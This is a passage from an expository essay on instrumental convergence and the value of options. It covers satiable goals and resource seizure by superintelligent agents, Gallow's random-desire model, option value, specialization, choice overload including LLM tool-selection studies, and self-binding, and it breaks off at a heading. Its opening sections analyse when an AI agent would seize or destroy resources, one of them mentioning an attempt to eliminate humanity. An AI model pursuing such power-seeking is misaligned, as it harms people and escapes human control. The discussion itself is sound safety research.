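If the first region already contained two 1s, the agent would be fully satisfied and would gain nothing from more energy. It would also lose nothing by burning the other region, so plans that burn it and plans that spare it would be equally good. A satiable goal can therefore remove the agent's reason to seize resources without giving it a reason to leave them alone. Even a tiny penalty for burning would then make the agent spare the region.

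An agent that cares about a region may still interfere with it. In the toy universe, an agent that values 1s everywhere will turn almost every 0 it finds into a 1 or burn it for energy, which is bad for any inhabitants who preferred the 0s.

The model can represent opportunity cost, because a cheap lunch can't use resources that the main plan needs at the same time. It leaves out most other downsides of acquiring power. Outcomes don't depend on chance, so the agent never risks failure, and only the final state counts, so delay carries no penalty. The agent also finds the best plan without effort. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that real systems must rely on approximations and may not find the plans their model predicts.

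Whether seizing resources gains an agent more than it uses up is a factual question. They argue that it probably would for a superintelligent system on Earth, where each square metre of land receives around ten million joules of sunlight a day. They add that richer supplies in space would not by themselves give the system a reason to leave Earth's alone, since it could take both. This is persuasive for a patient agent with an insatiable goal and little to fear from failure. An agent with a deadline might go to the richer supplies first and run out of time before taking Earth's.

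### Leaving less to chance

The agents in this model care only about final states, but Gallow's can also care about how they reach those states. For example, an agent that wants to calculate digits of π might prefer not to interrupt the calculation to gather resources. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent with randomly drawn desires and asks which choices it is likely to make.

For any two actions, he finds that the agent is equally likely to prefer either one. With three or more, it is more likely to choose an action that leaves less to chance. Gallow proves this for desires in which the value of each possible history of the world is an independent draw from the same normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. He measures how little an action A leaves to chance by

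‖P_A‖ = √(sum of P_A(W)² over all histories W),

where P_A(W) is the probability that A leads to the history W. An action with a certain result scores 1, and one that amounts to a fair coin toss scores about 0.71.

Suppose the agent can choose one certain result or either of two coin tosses, all with different possible results. It will choose the certain result about 37 per cent of the time and each coin toss about 32 per cent of the time. A coin toss is worth the average of its two results, and a very good result is often averaged with a mediocre one. The certain result is therefore more likely to be the best of the three options, though it is also more likely to be the worst. This effect doesn't require the agent to dislike risk, so it is separate from the caution that comes from concave utility.

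Gallow doubts that a tendency to leave less to chance favours acquiring power. An agent that makes itself more intelligent may not be able to predict what it will choose afterwards, so self-improvement could leave more to chance. The outcome of an attempt to eliminate humanity might depend on how people respond, even if the world would be more predictable without them. But Gallow also finds that random desires favour actions that allow more choices later, which may favour acquiring power.

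A reader of Gallow's online draft, *Instrumental Convergence?*, objected that in a long enough task, most agents with random desires would gain resources and technology early and use them later. Gallow replied that more plans include such a step, but that those plans are less predictable, and he didn't know which effect would be larger. The reader answered that nearly all the best plans could begin by improving technology, even if any particular plan that begins this way is no more likely to be best than any particular plan that doesn't. That would be enough for convergence. The reader added that better technology would still help in a fully predictable world where the agent has the same number of actions with or without it, although neither of Gallow's two effects applies there.

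Whether a technology is worth getting depends on how long it takes to build and how much time is left to use it. Suppose an agent wants to push a number as far as possible in some direction, and each move shifts it by 0.01. An upgrade that takes 90 moves to build would raise this to 0.1 per move. With 200 moves left, the agent can shift the number by 2 without the upgrade and by 11 with it, whichever direction it prefers. With 95 moves left, it can shift the number by 0.95 without the upgrade but only 0.5 with it, so it should decline the upgrade. The two choices are equally good at 100 moves.

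## Keeping options open versus specializing

An agent usually has to give up some options to use one of them. Someone with a travel voucher for the coast, the mountains or the city can't use it for the other two once she has booked the coast. On Tarsney's definition she has lost power, and she doesn't expect to get it back. But if she had kept her choices open until the voucher expired, she would have had no holiday.

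An agent that wants to achieve anything must close off options at some point, but deciding when is hard. It has a reason to wait if it may soon learn something that would help it choose, and a reason to commit early if delay has serious drawbacks or if it would do better by concentrating on one thing.

### The value of waiting

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, found that uncertainty about an activity's environmental costs can be a reason to restrict it. Claude Henry published a similar result the same year. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the basic model as a choice about a piece of land. Someone can develop it now, which is permanent, or leave it alone and decide again later, when they know how much each use is worth. A planner who only compares average benefits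 overlooks the chance to decide later with better information. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to business investment in a 1994 book.

Suppose a firm can spend 100 on a factory that will turn out to be worth either 150 or 60, with equal chances, and it can't get its money back. Building at once has an expected profit of 105 − 100 = 5. If the firm waits a year, it will know which value is correct, and it will build only in the good case. With a discount factor of 0.9, waiting is worth

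0.9 × 1/2 × (150 − 100) = 22.5.

Waiting saves the firm an expected loss of 20 (a 50% chance of losing 40) but costs it 2.5 by delaying the profit in the good case, for a net gain of 17.5.

However, the opportunity may not last. A rival might build first, or the site's owner might sell to somebody else. If the chance of losing the opportunity is q, waiting is worth 22.5 × (1 − q), which is less than 5 when q is above 7/9, or about 78 per cent. Bernanke's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (1980) gives the general rule that a firm should invest only when the costs of deferring a project exceed the expected value of waiting.

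Other changes to the example can also make it better to build at once:

| Change to the example | Build now | Wait a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 22.5 |
| The firm learns nothing during the year | 5 | 4.5 |
| The firm can undo a bad investment at no loss | 25 | 22.5 |
| The factory is worth 98 in the bad case | 24 | 22.5 |
| The opportunity has an 80 per cent chance of vanishing | 5 | 4.5 |

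So the firm should keep its options open only if it expects to learn something, a mistake would be both serious and hard to reverse, and the chance of losing the opportunity is not too high. As Fisher points out, the firm doesn't have to dislike risk, because the argument works even for an agent that cares only about its average payoff.

Economists have measured option value in two ways. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, explains why they differ, although Fisher had argued that they were equivalent. Arrow, Fisher and Henry's measure is the value of learning for an agent that has already decided to wait, which for the factory is 22.5 − 4.5 = 18. Dixit and Pindyck's measure is how much an agent gains from being able to postpone a decision that it would otherwise have to make now or never, which is 22.5 − 5 = 17.5. The value of learning can never be negative, because free information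 can't hurt an ideal agent. But it can be positive even when waiting is a mistake, because the agent may lose more from the delay than it gains from the information.

Some evidence suggests that firms behave this way. *Testing the Option Value Theory of Irreversible Investment* examined capacity decisions at Canadian copper mines. The theory explained the size and timing of the mines' investments well, and a statistical test rejected the simpler rule of investing whenever expected profit is positive.

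Deciding how much to invest is more complicated than deciding whether to invest. Earlier economists found cases where an agent that expects to learn more should keep less flexibility. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, argue that some of these are not real exceptions, and that the rest are unusual and probably unimportant in practice.

### Not knowing what one will want

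The firm knows it wants profit and is uncertain only about the factory. A person can also be uncertain about her own tastes. Suppose a woman packing for a holiday is equally likely to feel like reading or drawing when she arrives. Whichever she feels like will be worth 10 to her, and the other will be worth 4. She can expect 7 if she packs only a novel or only a sketchbook, but she gets 10 if she packs both.

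Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied preferences of this kind. His agents choose a set of options now and pick one item from it later. They always consider a set at least as good as any smaller set it contains, and they may strictly prefer two sets combined to either one alone. An agent sure of its later choice would have no reason for that strict preference. If the woman knew she would feel like reading, the novel alone would be worth 10, and adding the sketchbook would gain her nothing.

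Kreps proved that such agents choose as if they were uncertain about their future tastes. In a version with explicit probabilities, the value of a set A is

V(A) = sum over s of p(s) × [max over a in A of u(a, s)],

where s stands for the tastes the agent might have, p(s) is their probability, and u(a, s) is how much it would then value option a. The words "as if" matter, because the theorem concerns the pattern of an agent's choices and the agent need not think about its tastes at all.

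On this formula, an extra option adds value only if the agent might have tastes that would make it the best option. Otherwise it does no harm, but only because the model leaves out drawbacks such as the weight of the woman's bag.

In *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (2001), Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini note that Kreps later reinterpreted his model as one of unforeseen contingencies, in which an agent keeps extra options because something it cannot describe in advance might happen. They also extended the model to agents who sometimes prefer a smaller set of options, such as a man who would rather not have alcohol in the house.

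An agent that knows what it wants and how each option will turn out gains nothing from either kind of flexibility, because it can pick the best course immediately, even if that course leaves few options later.

### Why specialization pays

Agents often get better at a task by repeating it. Suppose a craftswoman can make pots or blankets, and in either trade she makes 10 pieces in her first year, 20 in her second, and so on. After ten years of pottery, she has made 550 pots. If she instead spends five years on each trade, she makes 150 pots and 150 blankets, or 300 pieces in all.

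Scale has a similar effect. If a printer spends 1,000 preparing a book and 1 on each copy, a run of 100 copies costs 11 a copy and a run of 1,000 costs 2. Dividing the 1,000 copies equally among ten books would make each copy more than five times as expensive.

Specialized equipment is the other common reason. A trawler catches more fish than a general-purpose boat but isn't much good for carrying passengers. The OECD calls equipment with only one specific use "dedicated" and notes that economists often cite fishing fleets as an example. The owner of a fleet does very well while there are fish. If the fish disappear, she can't easily put the boats to another use, so it might have been worth waiting to buy them.

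### When a partner can exploit the investment

Specialized equipment is also risky when its value depends on one other party. Suppose a supplier can spend 60 on a mould for door panels that fit only one company's cars. The panels are worth 100 to the car maker and cost nothing else to make. The mould would fetch 10 as scrap. If the two agree on a price of 80 and stick to it, each gains 20.

Once the supplier has paid for the mould, though, the car maker can demand a lower price. If they fail to agree, the supplier will get only 10, and the car maker, which has no other source of panels, will get nothing. Together they therefore gain 90 from a deal. If they split that evenly, the supplier receives 10 + 45 = 55 and loses 5 overall. A supplier that expects this won't buy the mould, even though buying it would have made the two firms 40 better off in total. Economists call this the *hold-up problem*.

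An enforceable contract can solve the problem, and so can having the car maker pay for the mould. The supplier can also protect itself by staying flexible. Suppose a machine that costs 70 could make panels for this car maker or for another one, which would pay 80. The supplier can now get 80 even if it makes no deal with this car maker, so an even split of the gain from a deal gives it 80 + 10 = 90, for a profit of 20. It will buy the machine, although the mould would have done the same job for 10 less.

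In this example, the supplier would be worse off without the second car maker, even though that car maker never buys anything. The woman who preferred a picnic would have lost nothing if the museum had closed, but she wasn't bargaining with anyone.

### Building capacity to keep a rival out

An investment that a firm can't recover may also work in its favour. In Dixit's 1980 model, an established firm, the *incumbent*, builds capacity to discourage a possible rival, the *entrant*. Suppose capacity costs 3 per unit to build and 2 per unit to run. The incumbent needs a price of at least 5 to justify building another unit, but once the unit is built, the 3 is already spent and the incumbent will produce at any price above 2. The entrant should then expect tough competition and may stay away. The incumbent has made a *commitment*, a restriction on its own future choices that changes what others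 expect and do.

*Forward induction and entry deterrence* (Brandts, Cabrales and Charness, 2007) tested a simplified version on 36 students in Barcelona. The students played 25 rounds in changing pairs, and the experimenters redrew the roles of incumbent and entrant each round without using those words with the students. Both players decided at the same time whether to compete. A player who competed alone got 120 points and one who stayed out got 60, but if both competed, both got nothing.

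Before this, the incumbent could prepay half the cost of competing. Prepaying didn't change its score if it competed but cut its score to 30 if it stayed out, so it could help only by influencing the entrant. An entrant who saw the payment could reason that nobody would give up 30 points just to stay out, so the incumbent must intend to compete.

Incumbents paid early in 42 per cent of rounds. When they did, they had the market to themselves 88 per cent of the time, and the entrant did 2 per cent of the time. When they didn't, the incumbent had the market to itself 56 per cent of the time and the entrant 12 per cent. Incumbents therefore usually kept the market even without paying early, but paying early still helped. Against the strategies that entrants actually used, an incumbent that meant to compete could expect 102.5 points if it paid early and 80 if it didn't.

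The entrants' plans help to explain this. The experimenters asked them to state in advance what they would do in each case. In 28 per cent of the plans, the entrant would compete only if the incumbent had not paid early, so early payment could deter some entrants. But in 58 per cent, the entrant would stay out whatever the incumbent did.

Brandts and colleagues also ran a version with 72 other students in which the entrant could pay early too, after seeing what the incumbent had done. By the same reasoning about thrown-away points, the entrant should now have the advantage, because it has the last chance to show its intentions. But incumbents ended up alone in the market in 45 per cent of rounds and entrants in only 15 per cent. Brandts and colleagues conclude that many players believed the first mover has the advantage. They acknowledge other possible explanations, including the way they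 laid out the game.

The experiment had students play two dozen rounds, which cannot establish how companies behave, and the game gave firms no way to share a market. But *Forward induction and the excess capacity puzzle* (Brandts, Cabrales and Charness, 2003), an earlier version of the study, also reports little evidence that real incumbents hold excess capacity. If rivals already expect an incumbent to stay, it may be able to keep its market without spending money on extra capacity.

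### Whether a specialist has less power

The craftswoman who spent ten years on pottery has 550 pots and no blankets. If she lives alone, she and someone who divided the years equally between pots and blankets can each do things the other can't, so Tarsney's simplest definition does not rank them.

Now suppose that other people will exchange a blanket for a pot. She can have any combination of pots and blankets that adds up to 550, which includes every combination she could have made by dividing her time. On Tarsney's definition, specializing has given her more power than any other way of spending the ten years. But she has this power only while others will trade on those terms. If only one weaver lives nearby, he may demand five pots for a blanket, and she can then get at most 110 blankets. If she had spent five years on each craft, she would have had 150 blankets and 150 pots.

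Specialization therefore tends to increase an agent's power when the agent can sell its product to many buyers, and to reduce it when the product is hard to exchange or one partner can set the terms. A company that builds a single-purpose plant usually expects to earn money that it can spend on other things, so its choice is a tactical exception. Practising the piano for thirty years out of love for it is a deep exception, because the pianist may never become a doctor or learn to sail, and she doesn't expect her playing to give her other choices later.

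## Choice overload and the cost of deliberation

An agent that keeps many options open still has to choose among them. For a *bounded agent*, finding and comparing options takes time, computation or attention.

### Deciding how much to think

Herbert Simon argued in the 1950s that people *satisfice*, or settle for something good enough, because they don't know all their options and can't work out where each would lead. A woman selling her house might set a price she would be happy with and accept the first offer that reaches it, without comparing every possible buyer. If no such offer comes, she lowers her price.

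Simon's idea leaves open how high her standard should be. Around 1990, the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald proposed treating thinking as an action with its own costs and benefits. If r is the result of a computation and a stands for an action, the value of the computation is

E over r of [max over a of E(u | a, r)] − max over a of E(u | a) − cost.

The first two terms are the two sides of Good's theorem about free information, so their difference is never negative. If subtracting the cost makes the total negative, the agent should act without doing the computation. A chess player with only one legal move gains nothing by thinking about whether to play it, since no result could change her move.

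Working out the value of a computation also takes computation, and doing it exactly can be harder than solving the original problem. Russell and Wefald therefore used approximations, such as valuing each computation as if the agent would act immediately afterwards. This can make an agent stop deliberating too soon. Suppose a woman would swap her picnic for a boat trip only if both the boat and the weather at sea were good. Checking just one would never change her plan, so each check seems worthless, even if doing both would be worthwhile.

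The psychologists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths helped to develop *resource-rational analysis*, which applies this idea to people. Researchers work out which way of thinking would give the best results, allowing for the time and effort it takes, and compare it with what people do. A method that leads to predictable mistakes may still be reasonable because it is quick. But almost any behaviour looks rational if researchers can freely choose how much weight to give time and effort, so these explanations are more convincing when someone has measured that weight separately.

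### How many options to inspect

Suppose the value of each option is an independent draw from the numbers between 0 and 1, all equally likely, and an agent must pay 0.01 to inspect one. The best of n options is worth n/(n + 1) on average, so an agent that inspects n options and takes the best can expect

n/(n + 1) − 0.01n.

The ninth inspection raises the expected value of the best option by 1/90, or about 0.011, which is more than the 0.01 that each inspection subtracts from the payoff. The tenth adds only 1/110, or about 0.009. The agent should therefore inspect nine options, for an expected payoff of 0.90 − 0.09 = 0.81. Inspecting 50 would give it about 0.48, which is worse than taking an option at random.

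The agent can do better still by deciding as it goes. If the best option so far is worth z, another inspection has a probability of 1 − z of finding a better one, and the average improvement is then (1 − z)/2. Another inspection is worthwhile when

(1 − z)²/2 > 0.01,

which is true when z is below about 0.86. So the agent should take the first option worth more than 0.86. This is satisficing, with a standard that depends on the cost of looking.

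| Options available | Inspect them all | Stop at the first above 0.86 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| 9 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| 50 | 0.48 | 0.86 |
| 99 | 0.00 | 0.86 |

An agent that inspects every option does very badly when the list is long, but one that knows when to stop does slightly better with 50 options than with nine, because it is less likely to run out before finding a good one.

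### When surplus options do harm

Extra options can't hurt an agent that can ignore them effortlessly, but filtering them can take effort. A man looking for one letter in a pile of advertisements has to glance at each advertisement to know that he can throw it away. Extra options may also distract an agent from the good ones, or make it regret what it didn't choose. Temptation is another reason to prefer fewer options, but it comes from a conflict between the agent's preferences now and later.

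A larger set of options can also be worse for an agent that sometimes misjudges them. Suppose only one tool in a set suits a job, and each wrong tool has an independent 1 per cent chance of looking better than the right one. An agent that picks the best-looking tool will be right about 91 per cent of the time with nine wrong tools, but only about 37 per cent of the time with 99.

De Lara and Dean (2024), in *Rational Choice Overload*, studied when a rational searcher would choose a default option more often from a larger set. They proved that this never happens if every inspection costs the same and the searcher knows how good the options tend to be. It can happen if any of three things changes:

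- **Inspections become more expensive.** A tired shopper may stop looking before she reaches something she likes.
- **The searcher fixes the number of inspections in advance.** If only one jam is better than the default, a shopper who tastes three will find it half the time among six jams, but only one time in eight among 24.
- **The searcher has to learn how good the options are.** A shopper who tastes several bad jams may decide that she is in a bad shop and leave, even though it sells a good one.

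None of these requires her to dislike large sets. Adding bad options hurts her because she can't tell they are bad without inspecting them.

### The jam experiment

The best-known evidence comes from Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper (2000), who set up a tasting table in an upscale grocery store with either six or 24 exotic jams and gave everyone who approached it a coupon for $1 off a jar. The larger display attracted more people, but only 3 per cent of those who saw it used the coupon, compared with 30 per cent of those who saw the smaller one (recounted in Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?*, 2010).

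This large difference is hard to interpret. The bigger display may have attracted more people who were never going to buy jam, and someone who leaves without a jar is not necessarily worse off. A second experiment by Iyengar and Lepper measured satisfaction more directly. People who chose from 30 chocolates rated their choice 5.5 out of 7, while those who chose from six gave theirs 6.3. When offered chocolates or money for taking part, 12 per cent of those who had chosen from 30 took the chocolates, compared with 48 per cent of those who had chosen from six.

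Scheibehenne and colleagues then combined the results of many studies in a *meta-analysis*. They measured each effect with Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within the groups. A positive d here means that people did worse with more options. The jam experiment had a d of 0.77 with 249 people, and the chocolate experiment had a d of 0.88 with 67 people. But across 63 conditions from 50 experiments, with 5,036 participants, the average d was 0.02 (95 per cent confidence interval −0.09 to 0.12). When Scheibehenne repeated the jam experiment with 504 people in a German supermarket, he found no sign of overload.

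### Why the meta-analyses disagree

Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman (2015), in *When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload*, found stronger evidence for overload in 99 observations of 7,202 people. Overload was more likely when the set of options was complex, the decision was difficult, or people were uncertain about their preferences, and it also depended on the goal of the decision. The overall effect was significant after accounting for these four factors.

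An average effect near zero can result from effects in opposite directions. In an earlier experiment by Chernev, choosing from 16 chocolates rather than four had an effect of 0.72 on people with no ideal chocolate in mind, but −0.36 on people who had one. Scheibehenne and colleagues also found that people with expertise or clear preferences did better with more options.

They did not accept this explanation of their result. In *Reply to Chernev, Böckenholt, & Goodman* (2011), a response to their critics' earlier comment, they removed every condition in which people had prior preferences or faced time pressure. The average effect in the remaining 56 conditions was still only 0.04. Removing their own studies as well raised it to 0.14, but the confidence interval still included zero. They concluded that lacking clear preferences does not reliably cause overload, and warned that adding preconditions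 to the hypothesis could turn it into "a moving goalpost".

The two teams asked partly different questions. Scheibehenne and colleagues asked what effect more options have on average, and Chernev and colleagues asked when more options do harm. The second question is more useful for predicting a particular choice, but conditions found by searching past experiments need to be tested on new ones.

Dean, Ravindran and Stoye (2022), in *A Better Test of Choice Overload*, argue that earlier tests probably missed real cases of choice overload because they had too little statistical power. Using more powerful tests, they found strong evidence of overload in new laboratory data.

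De Lara and Dean then tested their explanations on 621 people recruited online. Each option was a sum of money written as a string of additions and subtractions, so subjects had to do arithmetic to find the best one. The default was easy to read, and subjects had to uncover the other 1, 10, 15 or 20 options one at a time. Subjects chose the default more often from larger sets, mostly because they began searching and gave up before finding anything better. They were also more likely to stop after seeing poor options, which suggests they were learning about the set. Fatigue seems to have contributed too. Subjects did not behave as if they had decided in advance how many options to inspect.

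*The Choice Overload Effect in Online Recommender Systems* (Long, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes the largest experiment, which covered 1.6 million people on Alibaba, a Chinese shopping platform. All of them had asked a seller about a product without buying it. Each received a message showing that product, either alone or with one, two or three similar ones. Purchases were most likely with two products in total and fell with three or four, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *As Few as Three Options Can Be Too Many for Online Shoppers*.

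About two thirds of that fall came from people who didn't start looking, whereas most overload in de Lara and Dean's laboratory came from people who started and gave up. This may be because de Lara and Dean's subjects had signed up to make choices, while an Alibaba shopper could ignore a message. The fall was also larger during the working week, which would make sense if people have less time to compare products then.

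These experiments are strong evidence that extra options sometimes discourage people from choosing. They don't support a general rule that more options make people worse off, or that overload begins at a particular number. Three products were too many in a message to an Alibaba shopper, while a customer looking for her usual brand of jam can find it on a shelf of 24.

### Language models with too many tools

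AI agents built on language models can often use tools, such as programs for searching the web or sending email. The model usually has to read a description of each tool before using it. *The 99% Success Paradox* (2026) cites guidance from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, that tool descriptions can take up more than 50,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that a model processes) before the model reads the user's request.

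Accuracy often falls as the number of tools grows. *From REST to MCP* (2025) cites an earlier study that found losses of 7 to 85 per cent. The effect was much smaller in other tests. In *MCPAgentBench* (2025), a benchmark of tool use, scores for DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Qwen3-235B declined only slightly overall as irrelevant tools were added.

In *Overwhelmed by Choice*, Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026) investigated why language models are less accurate when choosing from long lists. They gave models from the Qwen3, Gemma, Llama and Phi families between 5 and 160 possible answers, only one of them correct. Accuracy fell on every task as the list grew, and it kept falling when they extended the list to 640 answers. A strong closed-source model also became less accurate with longer lists.

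Longer prompts did not fully explain the effect. Adding up to 7,520 tokens of irrelevant text changed Qwen3-30B's accuracy on a question-answering test by at most half a percentage point, but similar additions lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on a medical test by an average of 6.5 points. Lin and colleagues found that as the list grew, Llama's confidence in the correct answer dropped sharply while its confidence in the wrong answers stayed fairly stable. In the simple example of mistaken tools, by contrast, each wrong tool adds a chance of error without making the right one look worse. The models also favoured answers near the start of the list, and once they favoured an early answer, they were less likely to switch to a correct one that came late.

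Two remedies each raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by about 20 percentage points when it chose among 160 answers. One had the model pick winners from small groups and then choose among the winners. The other combined its choices across several shuffled versions of the list. Both reduce mistakes by using more computation for deliberation. Step-by-step reasoning also improved the model's accuracy, but it still did much worse on long lists than on short ones.

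A common remedy for having too many tools is to show the model only those that seem relevant. *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (2026) compares always showing five tools with varying the number by request, using collections of 20 to 3,251 tools. Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the right tool 93.1 per cent of the time with the variable list and 87.1 per cent with the fixed one. The gap was wider when the right tool was on the list but not ranked first, at 76.8 per cent against 60.9.

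A shortlist can also leave out the right tool for a request. In the largest collection, the fixed list included the right tool for 64.7 per cent of requests and the variable list for 61.9 per cent. But when the search system ranked the right tool between sixth and twentieth, the fixed list never included it, while the variable list included it 16.7 per cent of the time.

Another approach is to let the agent search for tools as it works. In *TheMCPCompany* (2025), the agent describes what it needs, receives the closest matches from a very large collection, and can try a different search if the results are poor. *Dynamic ReAct* (2025) describes a similar system and claims that adding context to the tool descriptions made searches 50 per cent more accurate.

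Extra tools can also help. In *OSWorld-MCP* (2025), which tests models on ordinary computer tasks, most models were more accurate and took fewer steps when they had tools as well as a mouse and keyboard. A tool that replaces ten clicks with one step can easily be worth the effort of reading its description.

### Whether greater capability solves the problem

A more capable agent may be able to inspect options with less effort. If each inspection in the earlier model reduced the agent's payoff by 0.0001 rather than 0.01, an agent that fixed its number of inspections in advance should choose 99 instead of nine, and could expect a net payoff of about 0.98. Inspecting all of 50 options would now do almost no harm, but inspecting all of 9,999 would reduce the expected net payoff to zero. Making the reduction per inspection a hundred times smaller therefore raises the number of options worth inspecting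 about elevenfold, but does not remove the limit.

The number of options can grow much faster than an agent's ability to evaluate them. An agent with 20 tools can form 3.2 million different five-step plans and 64 million six-step plans. No plausible increase in speed would let it inspect every long plan. Greater capability also tends to create new options. For example, an agent that learns to program can make its own tools.

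Extra options may still hurt capable agents less, because these agents may be better at recognizing what they can ignore. Scores in *MCPAgentBench* generally rose with model size, which fits this idea, though the large models tested with extra tools still lost a little accuracy. An agent with a reliable search system can keep thousands of tools and read about only the few it needs. It would have little reason to delete the rest, and doing so could leave it without the right tool for an unusual job.

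The effort of deliberating is therefore a better reason to leave options unexamined than to give them up. It matters most for options that an agent must consider just because they are available, such as tools whose descriptions a model must read before every task. Someone with a million dollars in the bank, by contrast, can buy lunch without first considering everything else the money could buy.

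## Binding oneself against later changes of preference

In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses has to sail past the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He wants to hear the song and still get home, so he has his crew block their ears with wax and tie him to the mast. If he begs them to let him go, they are to tighten the ropes. Ulysses can easily compare his options, but he expects the song to change which one he prefers.

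*Self-binding* means restricting one's own later choices because one expects to choose badly by one's present standards. Unlike burning one's ships in front of an enemy, it can work even if no opponent notices. Being tied to the mast stops Ulysses from steering towards the Sirens, even though it doesn't change how they sing.

The subset argument treats a complete plan as a single option, and the best plan for Ulysses is to listen to the song and then sail home. Without the ropes, he could start this plan but wouldn't finish it. The ropes take away his freedom to steer, so he will carry out the plan.

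### Plans that a later self will not follow

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, asked whether a person who makes the best possible plan today will still want to follow it later, even if nothing unexpected happens. In his model, a person at date τ chooses how much to consume at each date t so as to maximize

sum over t of λ(t − τ) × u(C(t), t),

where C(t) is consumption at date t, u is how much it is worth at that date, and λ is a weight that depends on how far away the date is. (Strotz used an integral, which does the same job in continuous time.) He gives the example of drinking champagne on 26 September. If a man values it more because that day is his birthday, the extra value stays the same as the date approaches. If he values it less because it is far away, the weight will change as it gets closer.

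Strotz proved that a person will always keep to the original plan only if the weight λ(t) at a delay of t periods equals k^t for some constant k, so that each further period of delay reduces the weight by the same proportion. The person then gives 1957 and 1958 the same relative importance in 1956 as in 1957.

Suppose instead that an agent gives full weight to rewards today and half weight to all future rewards, however distant. It can have 10 tomorrow or 15 the day after. Today it prefers the 15, which is worth 7.5 to it now, against 5 for the 10. But tomorrow the 10 will be available at once and the 15 will still be worth 7.5, so the agent will take the 10. Today it would therefore give up as much as 2.5 in immediate reward to delete the option of taking the 10.

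Impatience alone doesn't cause this reversal:

| How the agent discounts | Today: 10 tomorrow or 15 the day after | Tomorrow: 10 now or 15 a day later |
|---|---|---|
| Half weight for all future rewards | 5 or **7.5** | **10** or 7.5 |
| Weight halves with each day | **5** or 3.75 | **10** or 7.5 |
| Weight falls by 10 per cent each day | 9 or **12.15** | 10 or **13.5** |

The agent in the second row is very impatient, but it never changes its mind and has no use for self-binding.

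A person who doesn't foresee that their preferences will reverse will keep making plans and breaking them. Strotz calls such a person a spendthrift. Someone who does foresee the reversal can "precommit", either by making the unwanted choice impossible or by arranging a penalty for it. They can instead choose the best plan among those their later self will follow.

Suppose someone also offers the agent 6 today in place of the other two rewards. If it doesn't foresee the reversal, it will turn down the 6 because it expects to get the 15. But tomorrow it will take the 10, which it values at only 5 today. If it does foresee the reversal, it will take the 6, or pay up to 1.5 to delete the 10 and wait for the 15. An observer who saw it take the 6 might think it was too impatient to wait for the 15, when it actually expected its later self to take the 10.

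A penalty for taking the 10 would have to be more than 2.5 if it were immediate. If it came later, it would have to be more than 5, because the agent would give it only half weight.

### Temptations that hurt even when resisted

In Strotz's analysis, deleting an option helps only if the agent would otherwise have taken it. In 2001, the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer proposed a model in which a tempting option can hurt even an agent that resists it. The value of a choice set A is

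V(A) = max over x in A of [u(x) + v(x)] − max over y in A of v(y),

where u is how good an option is in the agent's considered view and v is how tempting it is. The agent gets the full u of whatever it chooses, minus a cost of self-control if something more tempting was available.

Suppose a man is choosing between a salad, with u = 6 and v = 0, and a cake, with u = 2 and v = 3. If he chooses the salad while the cake is on offer, he gets 6 − 3 = 3. If he chooses the cake, he gets 2. So he eats the salad, but he would have given up as much as 3 units of utility to go to a restaurant that didn't serve cake. If the cake's temptation rose to 5, the salad would be worth only 1 to him, and he would eat the cake, which would still give him 2.

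The man's preferences don't have to change between choosing the restaurant and ordering. The subset argument fails because the value of the salad depends on what else is on the menu. Gul and Pesendorfer later applied the model to saving by a consumer who is always tempted to spend everything he has. The more he has, the harder it is for him to hold back, so he might gain from putting money out of reach even if he would never have spent it.

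### Savings and cigarettes

Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006), in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, tested whether people would accept a restriction on their own money. Working with a rural bank in the Philippines, they offered 710 randomly chosen clients an account that blocked withdrawals until the client reached a date or an amount they had chosen. The account paid the same 4 per cent interest as an ordinary one.

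Of these clients, 202 (28 per cent) opened an account; 140 chose a date and 62 chose an amount. Ashraf and colleagues suspect that an amount is the stronger restriction, because a client who stops depositing can't get the money out. Most clients also bought a locked box for small deposits. Only the bank had the key, but clients could easily have broken the box open. The bank made exceptions for medical emergencies, deaths in the family and moves out of the area, but nobody used them in the first six months.

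After a year, average bank savings had grown by 411 pesos (about $8) more among clients offered the account, including those who turned it down, than in a control group. This difference was 81 per cent of the average balance before the trial. Some of the effect may have come from clients writing down what they were saving for, rather than from the restriction. Ashraf and colleagues acknowledge that labelling money for a purpose may itself help people save.

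Before making the offer, Ashraf and colleagues had asked clients to choose between hypothetical payments, one smaller and earlier, the other larger and later. Just over a quarter were more impatient about the near future than about the distant future, as in the reversal example. Women who answered this way were significantly more likely to open an account. The effect for men was similar but not statistically significant. The researchers argue that this link is evidence of either preference reversals or temptation, since people who had just answered carelessly would have no reason to want a restriction.

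In a study published in 2010, Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman tested a harsher device on smokers in the Philippines. They offered smokers an account that paid no interest, in which they could deposit money for six months before taking a urine test for nicotine. The money was returned if they passed and given to charity if they failed. Only 11 per cent of the smokers who received the offer signed up, but the whole group that received it was about 3 percentage points more likely to pass than a control group. The effect persisted in a surprise test at twelve months. If the offer affected only those who signed up, it made them roughly 27 percentage points more likely to pass.

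Most people declined each offer, but that doesn't show that most people can rely on their later selves. Someone who wrongly expects to resist temptation will see no need for a restriction. A smoker who doubts that the deposit would make her quit has a good reason to refuse, because she could lose the money and go on smoking. Other people may distrust the bank or have nothing to spare. Take-up measures how many people think a particular device is worth its drawbacks, and the number whose preferences will reverse may be very different. Because the people who signed up chose to, the trials also don't show that the same restrictions would help those who refused.

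### The Russian nobleman

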